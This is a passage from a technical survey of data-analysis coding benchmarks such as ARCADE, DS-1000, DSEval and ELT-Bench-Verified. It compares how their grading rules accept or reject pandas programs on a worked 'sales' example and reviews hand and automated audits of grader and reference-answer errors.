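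A notebook contains 6.8 problems on average in the older half and 9.4 in the newer half. Some problems in a notebook share only a table, while others are follow-up questions ("which of them...") or need a column that the code created several cells earlier.

These links matter less for the score than they would for an analyst, because the prompt always includes the reference solutions to the earlier problems, as in DSP. ARCADE therefore measures one step at a time. If a model got each step right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete nine dependent steps without a mistake only 39% of the time (0.9<sup>9</sup>). But an analyst who noticed a mistake would correct it before going on, and Yin and colleagues point out that a realistic test of a whole session would need a simulated user who does this.

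The reference solutions average 4.3 calls to pandas and similar libraries in the older half of the benchmark and 5.8 in the newer half. Two thirds of the newer problems need at least five calls. Problems that need more calls are harder. At pass@30, the team's own model, PaChiNCo, solved 57% of the new problems that need up to three calls, 50% of those that need four to six, and 41% of those that need seven or more.

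### ARCADE's first results

All of these scores are from the published version, and the models date from 2022 or earlier:

| Model | Existing notebooks, pass@1 | New notebooks, pass@1 | New notebooks, pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-002 | 53.0% | 23.4% | 54.7% |
| PaChiNCo | 48.9% | 18.0% | 47.7% |
| Codex-cushman-001 | 38.1% | 8.9% | 31.0% |
| PaLM 62B | 35.7% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.6% | 6.1% | 25.2% |
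| InCoder 6B | 28.2% | 3.5% | 15.8% |

The new problems are both harder and less likely to be in a model's training data, and the table cannot separate the two effects.

Yin and colleagues built PaChiNCo by further training PaLM 62B, a general language model with 62 billion parameters, on Python files and then on 3.8 million notebooks. On the new problems, the Python files raised pass@1 from 7.2% to 11.9%, and the notebooks raised it to 18.0%. But pass@30 rose more from the Python files (14.3 points) than from the notebooks (7.0 points). The notebooks may have helped mainly by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, much as CERT's code skeletons did on PandasEval.

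Codex-002's lead of 5.4 points over PaChiNCo on the new problems is less certain than it would be with 661 independent problems. The problems in one notebook share a table and an author, so results on them are probably correlated, as with DS-1000's variants. If the correlation within a notebook is 0.2, the standard error of Codex-002's 23.4% is about 2.7 points instead of 1.6.

In the preprint, Yin and colleagues also analyze PaChiNCo's wrong answers to the new problems. About 35% of them crashed, and the other 65% ran but produced a wrong result. In many of the latter cases, an analyst would see nothing to suggest that the result was wrong.

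There seem to be no published ARCADE scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so the benchmark cannot show how current models compare. More recent evidence on pandas comes from *BIRD-Persona* (November 2026), which tests models in both pandas and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Eight of the nine systems were less accurate in pandas than in SQL, after adjusting for differences such as how the request was phrased. The exception, Gemma-4-26B, often wrote SQL that failed to run. For eight of the nine, pandas accuracy also fell more than SQL accuracy as the number of columns grew. The paper's explanation is that pandas code must put several operations in the right order, keep track of intermediate tables, and return a result of the right shape. ARCADE's new problems were meant to be hard in much the same way, so current models probably still have this kind of difficulty, even if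 they would score far higher than Codex-002.

### Who wrote the requests, and about what data

The table below compares the three benchmarks. Yin and colleagues measured the request lengths and numbers of calls in the same way for all three. They don't state the unit of length, but it seems to be close to words.

| | DSP | ExeDS | ARCADE, existing | ARCADE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the request | Course instructor | Two students | Freelance data scientists | Freelance data scientists |
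| Written before or after the solution | Not reported | After | After | Before |
| Average length | 54, plus tests | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Problems per notebook | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Library calls per pandas solution | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Data | Files in notebooks with 35% of problems | Files from the original repositories | Files from existing notebooks | Recent Kaggle datasets |

Almost nobody who wrote a request for these three benchmarks was looking for an answer, unlike people who post on Stack Overflow. DSP's instructors were setting exercises, so they explained the problem at length, sometimes with the formula. The students and freelancers who worked from existing notebooks were describing code they could see, so their wording can be close to the solution. In one ExeDS problem, the request is to make a list of a table's columns, remove a particular item from it, and count what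 is left, which describes the program almost step by step.

ARCADE's new notebooks come closest to ordinary use, because the freelancers looked at an unfamiliar table and wrote a question before they had any code. But their guide told them to make the tasks complex and to avoid requests that take one line, and a working analyst makes many requests of that kind. Codex-002's score of 23.4% on the new problems therefore doesn't mean it would have failed three quarters of an analyst's everyday requests. The same caution applies to DS-1000.

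Real data files often require work that the request doesn't mention. In ARCADE's table of games, the number of players is stored as text with commas in it, and the playing time as a range followed by the word "hours". To find the most played game, a program must first convert the text to numbers. The person asking may not have noticed this, and a model given only the column names cannot detect it. The small tables in Stack Overflow posts usually have such complications only when the question is about them.

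### Plots, models and deciding what to ask

Plots are a basic tool of EDA, but the scores barely cover them. Huang and colleagues excluded cells that output a figure because it is hard to measure how similar two figures are. ARCADE's public release includes 59 plotting problems, which Yin and colleagues left out of their results for much the same reason. DSP's filter probably removed most problems that require only a chart, because plotting code often defines nothing for an assert statement to check. The plotting library matplotlib is still the second most common module in DSP, after NumPy.

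ARCADE also leaves out problems that involve fitting statistical or machine-learning models. About one problem in eight in DSP and one in six in ExeDS involve this. However, an ExeDS solution has at most five lines, and earlier cells in the notebook have often prepared the data and trained the model. One ExeDS task is only to print the slope, intercept and two other figures from a regression that the notebook has already run.

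A larger omission is deciding what to ask. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveyed tests of AI in data science and compared them with a list of 16 activities. These include preparing data, building models, identifying goals the data could serve, relating results to those goals, and presenting the results to other people as a story. The survey credits DSP with two of the 16 activities and ARCADE with three. It doesn't credit DSP with modelling, even though the hand-sorted sample includes machine-learning problems. None of the credited activities involves setting a goal or interpreting a result, and the survey found the same gap across most of the field.

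Yin and colleagues describe ARCADE's questions as exploratory data analysis, a term that can hide this gap. The freelancers who wrote the new notebooks did the exploring when they looked at an unfamiliar table, thought about what would be worth knowing before building a model, and chose the next question. The language model being tested is given that question and only has to write the code.

Interpretation can also be lost when a notebook is turned into a benchmark problem, as in an ExeDS problem about test scores in different US states. According to a comment in the original notebook, the task is to find how many states are above the mean verbal score and what this reveals about the distribution of scores. The ExeDS problem only requires printing a list of the states above the mean.

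## What each grading rule accepts and rejects

The benchmarks described so far use different rules to decide whether a program's result is right, and the rules disagree about some ordinary programs. A small invented table, `sales`, shows where:

| | region | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | North | 10 |
| 1 | North | NaN |
| 2 | North | 20 |
| 3 | South | 30 |
| 4 | South | 50 |

The intent is "average amount per region", and this is the reference solution:

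```python
out = sales.groupby("region", as_index=False)["amount"].mean()
```

The reference output is a table with the columns `region` and `amount` and two rows, North 15 and South 40. North's average is 15 because pandas skips the missing amount.

### Five programs for one request

Here are five other programs that a model might write:

```python
# Extra columns
out = sales.groupby("region", as_index=False).agg(
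    amount=("amount", "mean"), largest=("amount", "max"), rows=("amount", "size"))

# Row count
g = sales.groupby("region")["amount"]
out = (g.sum() / g.size()).reset_index(name="amount")

# Deleted row
sales.dropna(inplace=True)
out = sales.groupby("region", as_index=False)["amount"].mean()

# New label
out = sales.groupby("region", as_index=False)["amount"].mean()
out = out.rename(columns={"amount": "average"})

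# New order
out = sales.groupby("region", as_index=False)["amount"].mean()
out = out.sort_values("amount", ascending=False)
```

Only the row-count program gets an average wrong. It divides each region's total by its number of rows, including the row without an amount, so North comes to 30/3 = 10. The deleted-row program gets both averages right, but `inplace=True` makes it delete a row from the user's own table. The last two programs differ from the reference only in a column name or row order.

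These are the verdicts, given the particular tests described below:

| Rule | Extra columns | Row count | Deleted row | New label | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert tests (DSP) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Variable check (PandasEval) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Exact output match (ExeDS) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
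| Fuzzy output matching (ARCADE) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Surface-form constraint alone (DS-1000) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

**Assert tests.** The verdict depends on what the instructor chose to write. The table assumes these two lines:

```python
assert out.loc[out["region"] == "North", "amount"].item() == 15
assert out.loc[out["region"] == "South", "amount"].item() == 40
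```

The tests look up each region by name, so they accept extra columns and a different row order. The new-label program fails because its output has no `amount` column. Another instructor might have written `assert list(out["amount"]) == [15, 40]`, which rejects the new order. A third might have added `assert len(sales) == 5`, which catches the deleted row. The grading rule in DSP therefore depends on which instructor wrote the tests. DSP partly makes up for this by showing the model the tests, which contain the required column name.

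**The variable check.** PandasEval and NumpyEval compare the final value of `out` with the expected value, and the table assumes that the comparison is strict. pandas provides `assert_frame_equal` for this, which by default requires the same column names, row order and data types. Graders can relax these requirements. In one DS-1000 problem, Lai and colleagues turn off the data type check and allow small rounding differences. Even a strict comparison covers only `out`, so it doesn't detect the missing row in `sales`.

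**Exact output match.** ExeDS compares what the programs display, so suppose that each one ends with a line that displays `out`. Huang and colleagues convert numbers to two decimal places and remove explanatory text before comparing, so the rule accepts 15.0 in place of 15.00 but rejects an extra column. Of the 50 wrong outputs from JuPyT5 that they examined, 24% contained more than was requested, and another 8% came from code that did the right calculation but never printed the result. In one case, the model was asked for a table's dimensions and printed pandas' general summary of the table, which included the correct 17,135 rows and 17 columns along with much else.

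**Surface-form constraints** apply to the code itself. If the constraint forbids `for` and `while`, all five programs satisfy it, and so does any wrong program without a loop. DS-1000 therefore uses constraints only in addition to test cases, and the test cases would reject the row-count program here.

A constraint can enforce a requirement that the output doesn't show. One DS-1000 problem uses a sparse matrix, which saves memory by storing only nonzero values. The asker has set some values to zero and wants to remove them from storage without converting the matrix to an ordinary one and back. Comparing the values wouldn't show whether a program had done this, so the grader also counts the stored elements, and a constraint forbids four ways of making the conversion. But it is easy to get around such bans by accident. For example, a program can use pandas' `apply` to run a Python function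 on one row after another, which is about as slow as a loop, without containing the word `for`.

### How a wrong program passes

The first four rules in the table reject the row-count program only because `sales` has a missing amount. If the empty cell contained 15, the reference output would still be North 15 and South 40, but the row-count program would give 45/3 = 15 for North, and every rule would accept it. The program would still give wrong averages on tables with missing amounts.

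An output comparison directly shows only that two programs agree on the test data. Most notebook tasks come with a single dataset, the file that the notebook loads. If that file has no missing values, duplicate rows or ties, the benchmark can't detect mistakes in handling them.

More test cases help if they are varied enough. Suppose that a share *q* of possible test tables would expose a particular mistake, and that the grader draws *t* tables independently. The chance that the wrong program passes all of them is

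$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-q)^t$$

If *q* is 0.1, the program passes a single test 90% of the time and passes all 20 tests 12% of the time. But if the script that generates the tables never leaves a cell empty, *q* is zero for the row-count mistake, and even DSCodeBench's 200 tests per problem would not catch it. A single table with an empty cell, written to check for this mistake, would catch it. The number of test cases is therefore a poor guide to how strict a benchmark is.

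A wrong program is also more likely to pass by chance when the expected answer is short, such as a region or a year. Suppose the intent were "Which region has the higher average?" The right answer is South, and the row-count program gives it even with the missing amount. So does a program that compares the regions' totals or their largest single amounts. Similarly, one ARCADE request asks in which year the most played game joined the collection. If the table covers only a few years, a program that picks the wrong game still has a fair chance of giving the right year. A wrong program is unlikely, however, to produce an average such as 37.42 by chance.

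A researcher could make these tests stricter with fairly little work by blanking out some cells or duplicating some rows, then running the reference solution on the altered table to get a new expected answer. But the person who wrote the reference solution had no reason to consider missing values that were not in the original file. The reference might handle them badly, and the grader would then reject a more careful answer.

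### ARCADE's fuzzy output matching

Yin and colleagues wanted a grading rule for short requests that leave the form of the answer open. They object to unit tests for these requests because the tests only work if the code follows a fixed format, and people working in a notebook don't write code that way.

The first of the rule's two parts covers answers that are a simple collection of values. The grader converts lists, tuples, sets, NumPy arrays, Series and one-column DataFrames to a common type before comparing them.

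The second part deals with larger tables. It treats a table as a set of columns and each column as a vector of cell values. If *v* is the reference table, with columns *v<sub>i</sub>*, and *v̂* is the table that the model's code produced, the rule is

$$\text{accept } \hat{v} \iff v_i \in \hat{v} \text{ for every } v_i \in v$$

The rule requires every reference column to appear somewhere in the predicted table. It doesn't compare column names, so the new label passes. But it treats (40, 15) and (15, 40) as different vectors, so as written it rejects the new row order, even though the user didn't ask for any order.

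The rationale is that an answer is already useful if it contains all the necessary information, since a user can easily select the columns she wants. In a small sample, Yin and colleagues found several reasons why ARCADE's requests were underspecified:

| What the request leaves open | Share of underspecified requests |
|---|---|
| Which columns the answer should have | 30% |
| How to arrange a complex table, such as one with nested row labels | 25% |
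| Whether a list of items should be a list, a Series or something else | 25% |
| Other, such as answers in several variables | 20% |

Converting containers to a common type handles the third row of the table above. The column rule helps with the first row, but it accepts extra columns only in the program's output, not in the reference solution's. If the freelancer who wrote the reference solution had included the number of rows per region, a program that returned only the averages would fail. Swapping the two outputs can therefore change the verdict, because the rule tests containment, although Yin and colleagues call outputs that satisfy it "equivalent". The rule helps little with the second row, since two people can arrange the same figures in ways that have no column in common.

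This leniency lets a table with unnecessary columns pass. One ARCADE request is to list the three largest towns with their names and areas. A program that returned every column in the file for those towns would get full marks. The problem is worse when the extra columns are competing answers to the same question. A program could return two averages for North, one that skips the missing amount (15) and one that counts it as zero (10). It would pass if the reference contained either one, but the user would have to work out which was right.

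Output with extra rows still fails. If the request is for students with an average above 90, a program that returns the whole class is rejected because its columns are too long to match.

When a task is to change an existing table, ARCADE treats the changed table as the output, so the rule partly protects the user's data. All the columns of the correctly changed table must be present, so a program that deleted rows or overwrote an unrelated column would fail, but one that left extra working columns would pass. When the output is a new table, such as the average per region, the rule does not protect the original table.

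### DSEval and unwanted changes

None of the five rules requires a grader to check what else a program did to the user's data. *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added such a check in DSEval, a set of four benchmarks with 825 problems in all. One of the four is a reworded version of PandasEval and NumpyEval, and the largest has 396 problems about 31 datasets from Kaggle.

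DSEval applies an average of 6.5 checks to each problem. Depending on the task, they cover the value the code returns, the variables it should have created, and the behaviour of any function it defines. One check, applied to every problem, fails an answer that unnecessarily changed or deleted an existing variable, which Zhang and colleagues call an intact violation. In their example, a program asked to find the most dangerous decade to live in the United States finds it, but adds a column of totals to the user's crime table in the process.

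DSEval also records why an answer failed, and the five programs would get three different verdicts. The row-count program has a wrong output, and the deleted-row program is an intact violation. The other three have presentation errors, a category for results that are almost right but have extra columns, wrong labels or the wrong order. (A task's settings can tell the grader to ignore order.)

Because the categories are separate, Zhang and colleagues could recalculate the scores under more lenient rules. These are some of the results on the Kaggle problems, for models from 2023:

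| Agent and model | All checks | Ignoring intact violations | Ignoring presentation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoML with GPT-4 | 64.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| CoML with GPT-3.5 | 59.8% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| Code Interpreter API with GPT-3.5 | 42.4% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| Chapyter with GPT-3.5 | 34.1% | 35.6% | 55.3% |
| CoML with CodeLlama-34B | 27.8% | 28.8% | 39.4% |

(The last column is never lower than the one before it, here or in the paper's other results, so it may ignore both kinds of fault.)

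These systems lost between 1.0 and 2.5 points for unwanted changes. On these problems, GPT-4 lost more points this way than any of the other four models that Zhang and colleagues tried in CoML, although they write that more capable models are better at leaving data intact. The difference is only a few problems, and scores varied by up to two points between runs. GPT-4 also had more chances to lose points this way, because an answer counts as an intact violation only if it is otherwise almost correct.

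Presentation mattered much more for some agents. Chapyter scored 34% when presentation counted and 55% when it didn't, mostly because it printed results that it should have returned as values. ExeDS accepts printed results, so this would not have lowered Chapyter's score there. A person reading a notebook sees little difference between a printed table and a returned one, but the difference matters when other software has to use the result. Which score is more relevant therefore depends on whether a person or another program will use the output.

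A loss of one or two points may also understate the harm from unwanted changes. Like DSP and ARCADE, DSEval normally starts each problem from a correct state, but in a real session the changes carry over to later questions. If a user asks how many sales each region had after the deleted-row program has run, the answer for North will be 2 instead of 3, even though the code that counts them is correct.

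Zhang and colleagues also ran the benchmarks without the reset. Chapyter's score on the Kaggle problems fell from 34.1% to 26.0%, and CoML's with GPT-3.5 fell from 59.8% to 56.8%. On a set of pandas exercises, the Jupyter-AI agent's score fell from 78.6% to 55.1%. These drops include the effects of every kind of earlier mistake, such as a variable with the wrong contents, so they can't be attributed to unwanted changes alone.

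### The same program under two versions of pandas

A verdict can also depend on which version of pandas runs the code. Suppose that a model decides to count the missing amount as zero:

```python
sales["amount"].fillna(0, inplace=True)
out = sales.groupby("region", as_index=False)["amount"].mean()
```

DS-1000 uses pandas 1.3.5. In that version, the first line changes `sales`, so North's average becomes 10 and a grader that expects 15 rejects the program. In current pandas, any column or subset taken from a table behaves as a copy, according to pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026). The first line therefore fills the gap in a temporary copy of the column and leaves `sales` unchanged. The second line skips the missing amount and gets an average of 15 for North. The grader now accepts the program, but only because the first line no longer changes `sales`.

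If the intent were "average amount per region, counting missing amounts as zero", a program that used to pass would instead fail. The pandas user guide page *Copy-on-Write (CoW)* shows the same effect with `replace`, where the column keeps its old value after the call. Assigning the result back with `sales["amount"] = sales["amount"].fillna(0)` works in both versions.

A related habit is to select a column, then some of its rows, and assign new values to them. Before pandas 3.0, whether this changed the original DataFrame depended on details of the operation. The pandas team's release announcement says such a line "might modify df (unpredictable)". In 3.0, it never does. pandas gives a warning, but a grader that only compares results ignores it.

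The new behaviour also affects DSEval's check for unwanted changes. The `fillna` line altered the user's table under the old version but doesn't under the new one. The deleted-row program still alters the table, because it calls `dropna` on the table itself. But pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)* (2026) lists `inplace` as deprecated for `dropna` and ten other methods, so a later version will remove the argument. The program will then crash, and the output-based rules that accept it today will reject it.

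Some other recent changes can affect a grade without any change to the code:

- Since version 3.0, pandas usually stores dates read from text in microseconds instead of nanoseconds. A program that converts them to whole numbers gets results 1,000 times smaller.
- In version 3.1, sums and averages by group may differ from earlier versions in the last few digits. A grader that compares them with a stored answer needs to allow for rounding.
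- Some builds of numexpr 2.14.1, an add-on that speeds up arithmetic, occasionally returned wrong results for large tables, such as a column of zeros, with no error message. pandas 3.1 refuses to use it. Before that, a correct program could have failed on one run and passed on the next.

Lai and colleagues fixed the library versions for DS-1000 because the software environment is part of what defines a problem. This keeps scores from different years comparable, but it also means the benchmark tests how well a model writes pandas code from 2021. Code that uses `pd.col`, a way of referring to columns introduced in pandas 3.0, would crash in DS-1000's environment even if it were correct in current pandas. A recent model's low score can therefore partly reflect its use of newer features. Evaluators can address this by telling the model which version to write for, or by moving the benchmark to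 a newer version and rechecking every reference solution.

### Choices that the reference solution has already made

The row-count program is wrong only if 15 is the right average for North, and the table doesn't show whether it is. If somebody forgot to record a sale's value, leaving it out is reasonable. If the empty cell means nothing was sold that day, the average is 10. An analyst who didn't know which was true might prefer no average until she found out. pandas 3.0 made this easier by adding an option, `skipna=False`, that makes a group's average missing if any of its values are.

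The reference solution uses the default setting of `mean`, which gives one of these answers, and the grading rules measure agreement with that answer. A program that returns 15 gets no extra credit for also pointing out that one of North's amounts is missing. Under exact output match, printing the number of missing amounts next to the averages would make a correct answer fail.

Like DS-1000, DSEval leaves out some questions because they have no definite answer. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft the Kaggle problems, and their instructions required each question to have only one possible answer. For example, a question should ask for the mean and standard deviation of a particular column instead of "Provide a summary of the dataset". The instructions also ruled out open questions, which a person or another model would have to judge.

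The rules also don't check the conclusions an analyst draws from the output. Each average in the example comes from two recorded sales. An analyst could correctly compute averages of 15 for the North and 40 for the South, then report, based on only four sales, that sales in the South are typically worth more than twice as much as sales in the North. Her code would still pass every output-based rule in this section.

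## Hand audits of graders and reference answers

A grader can accept a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). Every grading rule allows some of both, but the rule alone doesn't show how often each happens with the answers models give. To find out, someone has to read those answers and compare their own verdicts with the grader's.

### Three audits from 2022

Lai and colleagues did the largest of the early checks. They drew ten problems at random from each of DS-1000's seven libraries, had Codex-002 write 40 answers to each, and reviewed all 2,800 by hand. They found that 1.8% of the answers the graders accepted were wrong and 0.5% of those the graders rejected were right. If about 43% of the answers passed, as on the full benchmark, correcting both kinds of mistake would lower the score by only half a percentage point.

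The results look worse when counted by problem. The grader accepted at least one wrong answer on four of the 70 problems (5.7%) and rejected at least one right answer on also four. With so few problems, each rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14% for the whole benchmark. Only ten of the 70 problems use pandas. The reviewers had also built the benchmark, so they already knew what each problem was supposed to mean.

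Yin and colleagues read only failures. They took 50 random wrong answers that PaChiNCo gave to ARCADE's new problems, mostly ones where the code ran, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The problem needed difficult reasoning or data transformation | 43% |
| The model misread the request, for instance by not rounding | 26% |
| The request was underspecified | 19% |
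| The grader rejected a right answer | 6% |
| The reference solution or request contained a mistake | 6% |

(43% and 19% of 50 are not whole numbers, so one answer may have been split between two causes.)

The last two rows, 12% of the failures, are clearly caused by the benchmark. The cause is debatable for the underspecified requests. One ARCADE request is to show the time of day and the fare for each airline, and several different tables would satisfy it. If we count these failures as the benchmark's too, it accounts for 31% of the total.

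Yin and colleagues describe their fuzzy matching's false-negative rate of under 10% as relatively low, but whether it is low depends on the denominator. PaChiNCo solved about 18% of the new problems on one attempt, and about 65% of its failures ran, so failures that ran make up about 53% of its answers. If 6% of those were right, the grader wrongly rejected about three answers in every 100 and accepted 18, so it rejected about one right answer in seven. This figure is rough because it rests on three answers in the sample.

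Huang and colleagues examined 50 of JuPyT5's wrong outputs on ExeDS. The code was incorrect in 56% and partly correct in 12%. In the rest, as already described, the model printed too much (24%) or nothing (8%). In one case of excess output, the model was asked for the ten most frequent words in a set of text messages. It printed the right words in the right order but added each word's count.

One of the partly correct answers shows how a small unstated choice can determine the grade. The task was to compute a classifier's average score in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. The reference solution divides the data into ten parts and gets 0.779, while the model used five parts and got 0.773. The request doesn't specify the number of parts, although an earlier line in the notebook uses ten.

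JuPyT5 failed 365 of the 534 problems. If the 154 crashes that Huang and colleagues classified were all the crashes, the other 211 failures produced a wrong output, and about 50 of these were wrong only because they contained too much. Accepting these overlong outputs would raise JuPyT5's score from 31.6% to about 41%.

### Why old error rates don't apply to stronger models

A fixed number of faulty problems accounts for a growing share of the failures as models improve. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 problems and that four are faulty in a way that makes every right answer fail:

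| Sound problems solved, out of 96 | Total failures | Failures due to faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 4 (7%) |
| 70 | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| 92 | 8 | 4 (50%) |

In general, if a share *f* of the problems is faulty and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, then

$$\text{share of failures due to faults} = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}$$

Faulty problems also make strong models look more alike. Suppose 4 of a benchmark's 100 problems are faulty and both models being compared fail them. A model that solves 94 of the 96 sound problems makes half as many real mistakes as one that solves 92, but their scores are 94% and 92%, so the first model appears to fail only a quarter less often.

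The 0.5% from the DS-1000 audit has the same weakness. It is a share of the rejected answers, and most of those were wrong because Codex-002 was usually wrong. By the same rough calculation as before, the graders rejected about 0.7% of Codex-002's right answers. If they rejected the same share of right answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, about 6% of that model's rejected answers would be right.

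The best agent on the current DS-1000 leaderboard fails about 114 of the 900 test problems. If the graders rejected its right answers on 5.7% of the problems, that would account for 51 of those failures. Finding the true number would require reading the failures. It could be much smaller, because a grader that rejected one of Codex-002's right answers may accept a different right answer. It could also be larger, because a stronger model may use methods that nobody considered when writing the graders.

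An audit outside data analysis suggests how much errors in a benchmark can affect scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, revising 1,143 and marking another 689 as uncertain. After the revisions, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained an error.

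### ELT-Bench-Verified

ELT-Bench tests a longer job than writing one notebook cell. An agent moves data from databases, files and web services into a central store, then writes SQL that turns it into tables for analysis. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 203 of these tables. A table passes only if all its columns match the reference.

An agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 had built two of the 203 tables correctly. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same agent built 46 correctly, or 22.7%. They still thought this was low because systems that write single SQL queries were already over 81% accurate on other benchmarks. They therefore investigated 81 tasks in which the agent produced tables that failed the comparison. These tables had 660 mismatched columns.

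The audit combined a model and a human reviewer. For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to write a query that reproduced the reference values exactly, so that it could identify where the agent's query differed. It succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then read the reports and assigned each column a cause:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
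| The grader rejected equivalent values | 156 | 23.6% |
| The column's description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| The reference values were wrong | 30 | 4.5% |

In one false reject, the column was described only as a country's GNP growth rate. The agent gave the rates as fractions and the reference gave them as percentages, so all 178 values differed by a factor of 100. Aruba's rate, for example, was 0.0441 in the agent's answer and 4.41 in the reference. One ambiguous description asked for matches won in "the 2010 season", which in football could begin in 2009 or 2010. In one case of wrong reference values, a column that should have marked posts by a website's most influential user instead marked posts by users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

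Zanoli and colleagues emphasize that 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks had at least one fault in the benchmark. In most of those tasks, the agent had also made a mistake. Only 12 of the 81 tasks (14.8%) failed because of benchmark faults alone.

The team changed the grader to allow for differences in rounding, percentages, ways of writing true and false, treatment of missing values, and row order where the task didn't specify one. They also removed the 30 columns with wrong reference values. The new grader alone raised the number of correct tables from 46 to 61, and removing the columns alone raised it to 50. Together they raised it to 66, or 32.5%. A second agent using the same model improved from 20.2% to 32.5%, although the audit had not used its failures.

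One of these allowances is questionable for data analysis. Where the documentation doesn't say how to handle missing values, the audit counts replacing them with zeros as correct, although this can change later averages, as it does for North's average in the `sales` table.

To check the audit, three annotators reclassified 50 of the columns, with 94.7% agreement on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. However, they worked from the model's reports, so a mistaken diagnosis in a report could have misled all three.

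A separate check was blind. Three engineers compared pairs of columns without knowing either grader's verdict. They judged all 20 of the newly accepted columns in their sample to be equivalent to the reference. But they also judged 7 of 15 columns that the new grader still rejects to be equivalent. (The paper also states that neither grader agreed with them on any of the 15, which can't be true if they found the other eight to be different.)

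If 7 in 15 is typical, more than 200 of the 474 columns still rejected are false rejects. Yet the main audit attributed 442 of the 474 to agent errors. The results may differ because the engineer in the main audit read a diagnosis of the agent's query, while the blind reviewers saw only the values and the description. The reviewers could therefore have accepted columns that looked equivalent but came from wrong queries.

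### Rebuilding DABstep's answers

DABstep, a set of data-analysis questions about payments, keeps the answers to its 450 test questions secret. *DABstep* (2025) explains that the questions were chosen to have short factual answers so that a program could grade them reliably, although even these answers can vary in form, such as "42" and "forty-two".

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, needed the answers for an experiment and reconstructed them from 2,199 public leaderboard submissions, which include the official verdict on every answer. Ye considered only answers that the official grader had accepted, and kept an answer if it had at least 75% of the votes for its question. This produced 401 answers. Ye recalculated 59 of them directly from the data, and all 59 matched.

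Before arriving at the 401, Ye excluded five consensus answers that turned out to be wrong when checked by hand. The official grader had accepted them, so either DABstep's own answers are wrong or its grader is too lenient on those questions, but Ye doesn't say which.

To test the reconstructed answers, Ye submitted a model's full set of answers to the DABstep leaderboard. The official verdicts agreed with Ye's on 382 of the 401 questions. On the other 19, the official grader rejected answers that Ye had marked correct using the reconstruction. Both gradings used the same scoring program, and Ye concluded that the errors were in the reconstructed answers, not in DABstep's.

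The cause was a loss of precision. The scoring program rounds two numbers to the precision of the less precise one before it compares them. The right answer to one question is 0.352294, and models that misunderstand a rule about blank fields get 0.353053. If the reference were rounded to 0.35, both answers would pass. Because of the same rounding, a model that calculated 0.353053 and reported it as 0.35 would presumably pass the official grading too.

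The 19 errors had raised the model's score on the hard questions from 52.4% to 58.1%. A second set of answers, from the same model with different instructions, gained only 3.0 points from the leniency, so a faulty answer key can affect some systems more than others. An overly strict grader can also mislead. In a 12-question pilot, the method under study had a significant advantage under an earlier scoring program of Ye's, but the advantage disappeared under the official rules.

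### Audits by language models

Reading thousands of answers takes a lot of work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find faults in a benchmark before anyone runs it. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and software environment for one task. The model checks whether these contradict each other and whether the instruction leaves out information.

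One test used 50 tasks from BixBench, a benchmark of data analysis in biology. Experts had reviewed these tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues traced the revisions to 24 faults and classified 21 as faults in the instructions. For example, one instruction asks for a comparison between patients with a disease and a control group, but the reference solution also adjusts for sex. A model that follows the instruction gets a different answer.

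Whether an error is assigned to the instruction or the solution is partly a matter of convention. An unmentioned adjustment for sex could count as a gap in the instruction or a mistake in the solution, and BenchGuard's rules class doubtful cases as instruction errors. But the experts' changes also suggest that the problems were mainly in the instructions. They changed only the question in 13 of the 17 tasks, and both the question and the answer in the other four.

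Five models together found 20 of the 24 faults exactly, while the best single model found 13. The audit cost less than $15. It also produced 383 reports, including duplicates, and many had no exact or partial match among the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 reports that didn't match exactly and found strong signs of further faults in 24 of them, which fell into five distinct groups. The sorting took less than an hour.

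The experts and the models missed different problems. One reference solution drops two samples that the instruction doesn't mention. All five models reported this, but the experts had not changed it. In another task, the experts added a requirement that the answer be a decimal, even though the grader already accepted percentages.

Tu and colleagues also audited ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks in scientific data analysis. Its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed it several times, but the audit found 12 faults, which they confirmed. One instruction names the wrong data file. Another requires a list of drugs written as chemical codes, but the grader checks for the drugs' ordinary names, so any answer that follows the instruction fails. People who already know what a task is meant to say can easily overlook such contradictions.

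A much larger automated audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. Rates were higher where tasks needed complicated software environments or grading. Many of BenchGuard's reports turned out to be minor, so these percentages are more useful for deciding which benchmarks to check than for correcting their scores.

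### Disagreements about ambiguity

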